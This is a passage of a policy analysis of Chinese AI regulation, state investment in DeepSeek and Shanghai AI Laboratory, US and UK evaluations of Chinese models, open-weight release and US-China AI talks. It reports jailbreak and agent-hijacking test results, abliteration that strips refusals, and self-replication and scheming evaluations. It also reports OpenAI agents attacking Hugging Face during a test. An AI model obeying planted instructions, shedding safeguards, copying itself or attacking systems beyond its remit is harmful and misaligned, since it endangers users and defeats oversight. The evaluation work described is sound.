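| Document | Legal force | Weapons, cyber attack and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Not named |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended October 2025) | Binding | General commitment to monitor and assess AI risks |
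| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | No category for them |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Guidance | All three named |
| Emergency response guide (September 2025) | Guidance | Covers AI-generated cyber attacks, among other incidents |
| Industry safety commitments (2024 and 2025) | Voluntary | General promises on testing and misuse |

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, but such a standard can become close to compulsory for public services. The drafters wrote this standard to support the filing process, so a chatbot company that wants approval has good reason to use the method the regulator expects.

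Companies do not have to follow the AI Safety Governance Framework to get permission to operate, and ignoring it breaks no law. The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published it with China's computer emergency response centre in 2024. An update in 2025 added preventing loss of control as a principle. The Framework's list of dangers includes biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, loss of human control, and the misuse of open-weight models. It also proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Officials can draw on the Framework when they write future rules.

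The industry commitments are closer to what American laboratories have promised. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to assess possible misuse in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, though the wording is vague. Five companies that had not signed the first version signed the second.

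Chinese regulation is therefore strictest about what chatbots tell the public and least strict about dangers that could kill large numbers of people. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar judgement but see the existing rules as a useful precedent. Officials already require tests before release and set numerical pass marks, so they could add tests for dangerous abilities without creating a new system.

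### Research, the armed forces and open weights

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Hangzhou start-up could therefore lawfully train a much more powerful model and use it internally for a year without filing anything, though it would break the rules if it opened an unfiled chatbot to the public. An untested model inside a Chinese laboratory is evidence of a gap in the rules, but is not enough to show that anyone has broken them.

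The gap matters because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. A Chinese laboratory running a similar test would not have to meet the Measures' requirements. Breaking into another company's computers would still be illegal under other laws, but those laws punish damage afterwards instead of catching problems in advance, as the Measures are meant to do.

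State sponsorship does not in itself qualify a project for this exemption, because Article 2 does not distinguish between private and state-owned organisations. A public chatbot from China Telecom has to meet the same requirements as one from the start-up, and internal research is exempt at private companies and state institutes alike. State funding may still indirectly make exemption more likely, because public institutes do a lot of research that never becomes a public service. Officials might also enforce the rules less strictly against state-owned companies, although there is no basis for this in the text.

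The armed forces are a partial exception, because who owns a system matters as well as how it is used. The Measures exclude systems for choosing targets or drafting staff papers without naming the armed forces, since such systems are not public services. But the Cybersecurity Law also leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. If a contractor adapts a commercial model for a military unit, the public rules no longer apply to it, and it comes under military rules that outsiders cannot read. Those rules may be strict, since commanders have reason to want weapons that work as intended.

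Open-weight models are harder to classify because the national standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, and it isn't clear that offering model weights for download meets that definition. A developer that also runs a chatbot has to file the chatbot, and anyone in China who builds a public service on the downloaded model has to file that service. But someone who runs the model privately doesn't have to file, and neither does a foreign company that uses it to serve customers abroad.

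Some of the testing carries over to the downloaded copy. The standard applies its 90% pass rate to the model's original output, before any filter, so a developer has to train the model itself to pass. But a user with the weights can retrain it. None of the binding documents requires a developer, before publishing a model, to check what a determined user could make it do, although the Framework recognises the danger.

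The standard goes further for models installed on phones and other devices. It says each device should have a security module that screens the model's output and keeps logs, and the maker should update the module's keyword list over the internet. This works only while the maker controls the software, and it doesn't have that control when anyone can copy the weights.

### Promoting and restraining AI at the same time

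The Measures combine the CAC's two jobs, regulating AI and helping to expand computing. The NDRC, MIIT and MOST also signed them. Article 3 gives equal weight to development and security, and Article 6 calls for sharing computing power and encourages the use of secure and trustworthy chips. When the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, it put support for computing infrastructure and stronger monitoring of AI risks in the same article.

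The history of the Measures shows officials giving ground to developers. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and issued the final version three months later, with several changes:

- The draft required a security assessment for every public generative AI service. The final version limits this to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.
- The draft made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version asks them to take effective measures to improve it.
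- The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version has no deadline.
- The draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version drops them and relies on penalties in other laws.
- The final version added the explicit exemption for research and internal use.

The law firm Han Kun (2023) concluded that the final text was more lenient toward immature services than the draft and did more to encourage innovation. PwC (2023) attributed the revisions to feedback from those affected and also saw support for innovation in them. This is a documented case of the government relaxing AI rules partly to promote growth. It is weaker evidence that the government put growth ahead of safety, because some of the original demands were impossible to meet. No developer can guarantee the truth of billions of web pages, for example. The final text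 also kept the ban on subversive content.

State control has also delayed growth. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but could not offer it to the general public until 31 August, two weeks after the Measures took effect. ChatGPT was spreading around the world during those more than five months, though Baidu probably used some of the time to improve its product.

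More recent rules cover human-like AI services, which imitate a personality and can form an emotional bond with users. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before then, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were to disable custom human-like agents. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over a conversation if a user threatened suicide. These measures are meant to keep users safe and have little to do with protecting the Party from criticism.

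Officials are evidently willing to make large companies delay or even withdraw a product over content or harm to users. Neither case involved a model that might help build a weapon or escape human control. One likely reason for this focus is that the CAC is responsible for what appears on the Chinese internet, so it has a strong interest in stopping a chatbot that embarrasses the leadership. No civilian agency has as clear a duty to stop a dangerous model that the public never sees.

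### Emergency plans and the missing AI law

Chinese policy deals with AI disasters most directly through emergency planning. In February 2025 the government's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. In April Xi told a Politburo study session that China should set up early warning and emergency response systems for AI risks. TC260 followed in September with a guide for companies that run generative AI services.

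The guide sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and follows the four stages of China's general law on emergencies: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. For example, if criminals began using the start-up's chatbot to write attack software, automated monitoring of inputs and outputs should reveal it. The company would judge how severe the incident was, act to contain it and later review its response.

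A guide for running services is of limited use against a model that causes harm during training. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, argue that China has done too little to prevent AI emergencies. They compare the measures they want to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They mainly propose that regulators require frontier safety policies, in which a developer announces in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would count as dangerous and how it will respond. For example, a developer might commit to keeping a model's weights private if the model gave a beginner substantial help in making a pathogen.

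This would cover research and internal use, because the tests would take place during development. But it would leave much to the developer, who might set the threshold too high or stop testing when a rival got close, so Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require both the policies and the evaluations. When they presented the proposal in June 2026, China had no such binding requirement for frontier models.

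China also had no general AI law. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. The rules that Zhang and colleagues survey are separate measures, standards and guides, along with some new language on AI in the Cybersecurity Law. This approach lets officials react quickly to new products, as they did with AI companions, but most of the binding duties begin only when a company offers a product or service to the public. A general law could regulate the development of dangerous models directly, though legislators could also write one mainly to promote the industry.

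### President Trump's claim

President Trump told Ross Douthat in a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November 2026 that "China has no guardrails, by the way" (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026; Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). He made the remark while explaining that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want regulations that would put the United States far behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

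The claim is false for public chatbots. A Chinese company must pass an assessment before launching one, and the United States has no comparable federal requirement. Trump had gone further in a Fox News interview in September, claiming that "you can do anything in China", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*, but Baidu's experience in 2023 suggests otherwise.

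He would have a better case if he meant catastrophic risks. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, including help with weapons, cyber attacks and models that evade their developers' control. They must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. China has no binding equivalent. The California law is limited, though, because each developer writes its own framework and the state sets no minimum standard for it.

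These are state laws, however, and Trump's administration has opposed them. Lautier points out in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Zhang and colleagues note that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress. Trump was complaining about a lack of guardrails in China while trying to remove the American rules that go furthest beyond China's.

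Douthat objected in the interview that China has the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump replied that whatever Xi says there is law, which is close to his September remark that "President Xi is the guardrail". Trump exaggerates, since Chinese officials and companies follow many written rules, but he has a point that little can restrain the leadership. When his administration barred Anthropic from government work as a security risk, a federal judge ruled the move illegal. A Chinese developer would have little hope of winning such a case against the Party's leaders. China's rules for chatbots would not stop those leaders from having a state laboratory or the armed forces take a serious risk with AI.

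## DeepSeek and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Chinese law does not require tests for dangerous abilities, so developers decide whether to run them. If state support made developers careless, a state-backed institute would probably test less than a private company. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, make a useful comparison, although they differ in more than funding.

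### DeepSeek's private beginnings

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started with two university classmates, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). High-Flyer used mathematics and AI to choose investments, and its profits funded DeepSeek. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* reports that DeepSeek later used High-Flyer's private computing cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, for which the fund had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the American export controls of 2022.

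DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026. By then it had released V3, R1 and V4, so private money paid for the models that made it famous. It may have received smaller state support, such as tax relief, that leaves little public record.

### Official attention

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang spoke at a meeting that Premier Li Qiang held with experts and business people. Four weeks later he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with leading private entrepreneurs. Such invitations show banks, state companies and local officials that the leadership approves of a company, though they bring no money.

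The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports and that officials were screening would-be investors. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported shortly before that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. If the reports are right, the restrictions were presumably meant to keep staff and secrets in China, but they would also make it harder for DeepSeek's researchers to discuss safety with foreign colleagues.

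According to the *Financial Times*, officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips for its failed attempt to train R2. It is unclear how much official pressure influenced that choice or the company's later work with Chinese chipmakers, since any developer that can't count on buying Nvidia chips has good reason to make the alternatives work. None of these reports describes officials asking DeepSeek to run or skip a safety test.

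### The national AI fund and state venture capital

Also in January 2025, MIIT and the Ministry of Finance set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Unlike the Big Fund, which invests mainly in chip companies, the new fund is for young companies throughout the AI industry, from computing and data to robots. Leia Wang points out in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the two ministries acted days after the United States tightened its chip controls. Within a year, the NDRC and the Ministry of Finance added a national venture fund of 100 billion yuan, which also covers other priority industries.

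The state became the main source of Chinese venture capital partly because other investors left. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. New financial rules and China's crackdown on its internet companies drove away private Chinese investors. By 2024, state-owned capital made up 82% of new commitments to venture funds.

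Most state venture money passes through several intermediaries before it reaches a start-up. A ministry or local government commits capital to a "guidance fund", whose managers are supposed to follow industrial policy. Managers of national funds rarely pick companies themselves, and pass much of the money to regional funds and private venture firms, which know the industry better. Those firms buy shares in start-ups and hope to sell them at a profit, often when a company lists on a stock exchange.

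This long chain weakens central control. Guidance funds officially have 15 to 20 years to get their money back, but Leia Wang finds that their actual horizons are usually much shorter. A fund manager who has to show results in a few years will probably care more about a start-up's growth than about its tests for rare dangers. Private venture investors have the same incentive, so state money may rush a developer, but no more than private money would.

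### State shareholders in DeepSeek

DeepSeek was an exception, because the national AI fund invested in it directly. The fund put in about $150 million in June 2026, far less than it had once intended, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. It had earlier planned to lead the round. Liang himself supplied about $3 billion. Most other investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages, give up their votes and keep their stakes for five years. Only the state fund kept voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

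The state's share grew quickly in the second round. The size of the first round comes from Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026). The other figures below come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised in East Money's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| From state investors | 2% | 27% |
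| From the national AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

In the first round, 2% comes to about 1 billion yuan, so the national fund was nearly the only state investor. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two state-backed securities firms invested in the second round. Registry records that Yicai examined in November confirm that several of them hold stakes.

State investors own about 5% of DeepSeek, although they supplied 27% of the money in its second round. The round raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, so it bought about 17% of DeepSeek. State investors got 4.6% of the company in that round, adding to a small stake from June. The national fund, which has voting rights, owns less than half a percent, while Liang still has 67.4%. Outside investors had almost no room to negotiate terms and received limited information, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東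 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, and some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the structure.

Shares therefore give the state little formal control. It has more influence through Nvidia import permissions and the approval DeepSeek will need for its planned 2027 stock-market listing. The reported investment terms include nothing about safety.

### What DeepSeek has tested

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, long technical papers and some of its software, but it was slower to publish safety results. Its most detailed safety account appeared in September 2025 with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, eight months after the model's release. DeepSeek's researchers rated R1's safety without filters as "moderate", about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and said that the filters on DeepSeek's service improved it a lot. They admitted that users could trick R1 into giving plans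 for making explosives, that the model's reasoning made such plans more workable, and that anyone with the weights could remove its protections through further training.

DeepSeek has also reportedly tested its models for self-replication (copying themselves to other computers without permission) and for skill at cyber attacks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it has not released the results. The tests suggest that someone at the company takes these dangers seriously. Without the results, outsiders cannot know what DeepSeek found, or whether it would have held back a model that showed these abilities.

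### American tests of DeepSeek

Much of the independent evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives two results that bear directly on safety:

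- Testers used a common jailbreak, a form of words meant to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.
- Testers also tried to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions for them to follow instead of the user's. Agents built on R1-0528 obeyed 12 times as often as those built on leading American models. In the simulation they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

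The Commerce Department has an interest in these results because it administers the chip controls and promotes American AI. Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the findings by declaring that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models. Even so, CAISI has published findings that are awkward for Lutnick's message. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its most cost-competitive American rival on five of seven benchmarks, though it put V4's abilities about eight months behind those of leading American models. In 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance.

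The test method is a bigger concern. According to CAISI's description of a later evaluation, its staff download Chinese models and run them on their own servers, but use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services with the companies' filters switched on. The Chinese models are therefore tested without any filters their developers' own services would add. This is a fair test of what a stranger can do with a downloaded model, but a less fair test of DeepSeek's chatbot. If the 2025 test used the same method, filters account for some of the gap between 94% and 8%, but nobody has published a test that measures how much.

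### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with the city government's backing. RAND describes such laboratories as a way for local governments to speed up research and train specialists. Officials helped create the Shanghai laboratory, so unlike DeepSeek, it did not have to attract the state's attention. Reliable figures for its budget and stock of chips are hard to find, so a comparison of computing per researcher isn't possible.

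Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes open-weight models, including the InternLM family, and tools for testing other developers' models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has argued for an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, as along a 45-degree line on a graph. This is closer to a slogan than a law, because there are no agreed units for measuring safety or capability.

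In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. According to Zhang and colleagues, it includes detailed thresholds for cyber attacks, biological threats and loss of control. Each danger has two thresholds. The "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches it should add protection and oversight before going further. The "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it may have to stop development or keep the model private.

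One of the framework's red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with two existing benchmarks. WMDP-Bio has multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and LAB-Bench tests practical research skills such as reading figures and planning experiments. A high score on either is a reason for concern, but it falls far short of showing that a beginner could make a pathogen with the model's help. The framework also recommends that developers predict a model's abilities before training it and keep monitoring it after release.

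The laboratory applied the framework in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covered Chinese and American models. No model crossed a red line. The results by area were:

| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | All models below the yellow line |
| AI research without human control | All models below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most below, some reasoning models above |
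| Deception and scheming | Most below, some reasoning models above |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most above the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Could not rule out that most were above |

The laboratory has some stake in these results, since it builds models itself, set the thresholds and ran the tests. But the results are not favorable to Chinese AI, or to AI in general. The cyber finding is also outdated, because the models CAISI tested a year later were much better at attacking computers.

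Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is voluntary and meant mainly as an example for other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic published similar policies in 2023, about two years earlier. DeepSeek has not yet published a comparable one.

### The newest Chinese models

By the summer of 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from two other private companies, Z.ai and Moonshot. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release in June. Its safeguards were better than the 2025 results for DeepSeek would lead one to expect:

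- CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on agents built on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks did get through, sooner than with American closed models but later than with other open-weight ones.
- The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the best of 30 jailbreaks. When a jailbreak did work, the answers tended to contain less useful detail.
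- It answered dangerous biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones.
- On ten tasks that required it to develop working cyber attacks without any stated malicious purpose, it never refused.

Z.ai itself published no results for safeguards, hijacking or cyber attacks.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then worked with CAISI to assess Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI has no product to sell, though Britain shares many of Washington's security worries. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests. In the first, a model gets a version of the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch for a known flaw, and has to build the strongest attack it can. In the second, it attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. That attack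 has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws giving full control of the target | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for this comparison to measure the models' full capabilities. Kimi K3's own safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Its one complete success is worrying, but the simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and the network's designers had deliberately left a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

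That July, UK AISI separately found that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. This fits CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026 with cyber skills like those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A lag of a few months can still mean a large practical difference. Kimi K3 never gained full control in the browser test, while the best American models did so about half the time.

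### Publishing the weights

A lag of a few months matters more when the model that catches up is open-weight. OpenAI can block a user or add a filter if criminals abuse one of its hosted models, but Moonshot cannot take back copies of a model once it has published the weights. Users can also remove the model's refusals, for instance by "abliteration", which edits out the internal pattern that produces them. CAISI therefore treats its jailbreak results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

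The usual argument for withholding a model is that it gives defenders time. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that this depends on who can get a substitute. State agencies and organised criminals can steal a model, copy it through distillation or wait for a competitor's. Volunteers who maintain free software often can't. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so the chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). In his baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the weights at the start would have given access to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders.

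A third group, amateur attackers, weakens this apparent case for publishing. They have few other routes to a powerful model, so nearly all of them gain from its release. Commey also takes into account that released weights cannot be recalled. He finds that each of the four policies he compares, from tight control to release with few restrictions, is best under some assumptions. The rates are illustrative, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones.

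The Chinese lag also gives defenders some unplanned time. Suppose they can use an American model to find and fix flaws as soon as it is released, and that this takes them three months on average, with waiting times distributed as in Commey's model. Then 74% would have finished after four months and 90% after seven, when a similar Chinese model became free to download. Defenders without access to the American model would not get this head start.

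Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish weights. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT), says they hope to win users and then sell them cloud services and support. Customers can also run an open model on their own chips, so it can spread without using the developer's scarce ones. The government encourages open release too. That encouragement may be the clearest way Chinese policy affects the safety of these models, because open release puts them beyond anyone's control, whether or not their developers tested them.

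### Whether a test has delayed a release

No published account shows a Chinese developer delaying or changing a frontier model because of a test for dangerous abilities. The reported delays to DeepSeek's R2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.5 had other causes. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment on the 23rd, which left four days to act on it. Whether the Shanghai framework would lead a developer to delay or change a model is also untested, since its evaluations found no model over a red line. A Chinese company may have held something back without saying so, since companies that publish few results are unlikely to announce such a decision.

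American developers have a better but still mixed record here. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests. To see what a hostile user might achieve, its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyber attacks. OpenAI released the original after they concluded that even the retrained version stayed below its threshold for high risk. One of their arguments was that the model added little to the capabilities of existing open models, several of the best of which were Chinese. In 2026 OpenAI shelved a planned release outright. Elon Musk's company xAI, however, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one weeks later.

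### Does state backing explain the difference?

State investment probably does not explain DeepSeek's poor results, because CAISI recorded the 94% figure in September 2025, nine months before any state body owned a share in the company. Liang had met both Xi and the premier by then, so official favour might have encouraged haste, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Z.ai is also evidence against a simple link between state backing and weak safeguards. It had taken money from several local state funds in early 2025, yet it produced a model with stronger safeguards than DeepSeek's. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most state-backed of the three, has published the most about catastrophic risks. This is weak evidence that state backing goes with more safety work, because the laboratory is a research institute whose income does not depend on beating rivals to market. It can publish a framework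 with red lines without much risk of losing customers. Three organisations are also far too few to separate the effect of ownership from other factors.

A developer with enough computing to serve the public can run many safety tests, although scarce computing is a popular explanation for thin safety work in China. American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese ones did, by a Rhodium Group estimate that BOFIT cites. But trying 30 malicious requests with each of 30 jailbreaks takes only 900 prompts. Even the simulated network attack, at ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, uses at most a billion tokens, while Chinese models processed about 140 trillion a day in March 2026. A shortage of chips is a better reason for doing less safety research, which can involve training a model many times.

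Commercial pressure explains more. Analysts describe a "DeepSeek death zone" in which rivals can match neither its performance nor its prices, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Mint reports that some of DeepSeek's investors have pushed it to find more ways to charge users. American laboratories also face fierce competition, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, while DeepSeek has raised about $23 billion. California law also requires the two American companies to publish safety frameworks.

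So far, the evidence shows no link between state backing and the amount of safety work in China. Leading Chinese companies publish less about dangerous capabilities than OpenAI and Anthropic do, regardless of who their shareholders are. DeepSeek may soon provide a better test of whether ownership matters, because it released V4 before it had any state investors. If CAISI repeats its hijacking and jailbreak tests on DeepSeek's next large model, the results can be compared with results from before the state invested. However, the company's new private shareholders and planned listing could explain any change just as well.

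## Chinese and American talks on AI risk

American officials can test a Chinese model once its developer publishes the weights, but they can't see what happens in a Chinese laboratory before then. Chinese officials have no better view of unreleased American models. Each government therefore depends largely on the other for early warning of an accident or an unusually dangerous system. The two governments have discussed AI risk since May 2024. By late November 2026 they had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither had announced that the channel was working.

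### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese delegation included people from the NDRC, MOST and MIIT, which promote computing, and from the CAC, which regulates chatbots. Each side explained how it managed AI risk. The Americans then objected to China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

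In May 2024, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only people, never AI, would decide to use nuclear weapons. China came close to doing so on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over that decision. The leaders also called for care in developing military AI.

The Lima statement applies only to the final decision to launch nuclear weapons, and it has no means of verification. If an AI program that reads radar data wrongly reported a missile attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, a person would still decide whether to launch, as the statement requires, but the decision would be based on the program's mistake. The commitment also required little change from the United States, whose policy was already to keep people in control of nuclear launches. Its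 main value is that each government can now hold the other to a commitment that both have published.

The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden. Neither government gave a reason, but there are several plausible ones. China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Two weeks after the Lima meeting, the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Biden also had little time left in office. His successor, Donald Trump, spent much of 2025 in a trade war with China.

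### The Washington agreement

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Serious bargaining began on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security. The two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered the AI talks in one sentence at the end of a report on trade.

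Trump, however, seemed to oppose international controls on AI. He told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI". Two days later, while hosting Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

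The White House nevertheless announced two agreements late on 25 September: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". It also claimed, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), that both countries would use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry announced both agreements but called them the "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". When a journalist asked about Trump's term, the ministry's spokesperson replied politely that China attached importance to the American usage.

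The difference in names could cause confusion about what the channel is for. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but someone who took the term literally might think that the channel covered only machines far more capable than people, and not an ordinary AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) says in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it also isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other.

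### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". They would also work on the direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

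Exchanging test methods would be the most substantial of these. China has a compulsory test for chatbots but none for dangerous abilities, while American government testers have experience with cyber attacks and biology. Sharing tests is also less likely to backfire than sharing partial safety fixes. But a detailed test of hacking ability can reveal which attacks its designers know about, so the testers would probably share general methods before the questions.

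Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House had not published its own account by 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, so the American column below uses remarks by Trump and Bessent on and after the day of the meeting. The Chinese column uses the official readout carried by Xinhua.

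| Subject | American officials | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Both leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general | No separate claim | Xi said the two countries should ensure it |
| Guardrails | Trump said he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" | Xi called for coordination to prevent AI safety risks |
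| Wider cooperation on AI | Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards | Trump called for closer cooperation on "super intelligence" |
| Incident channel | No announcement that it had opened | No mention |
| Chip controls | Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" | No mention |

The Chinese readout attributes the sentence on human control to Xi and the call for cooperation on super intelligence to Trump. By its account, the two men's joint agreement was to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times describes both sides as pledging greater cooperation on AI, which goes further than the two separate remarks in the readout.

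The claim about military AI rests on an interview Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes at length. China's silence does not disprove the claim, since governments often leave things out of readouts, especially about military matters. Bessent may also have mistaken Xi's usual remark about human control for a promise about weapons. After the Lima meeting, both governments published the nuclear commitment in similar words. Until they do the same here, Bessent's account is better evidence of what the American side believes than of what China has accepted. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

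Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a White House briefing on 20 November, saying the technology "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
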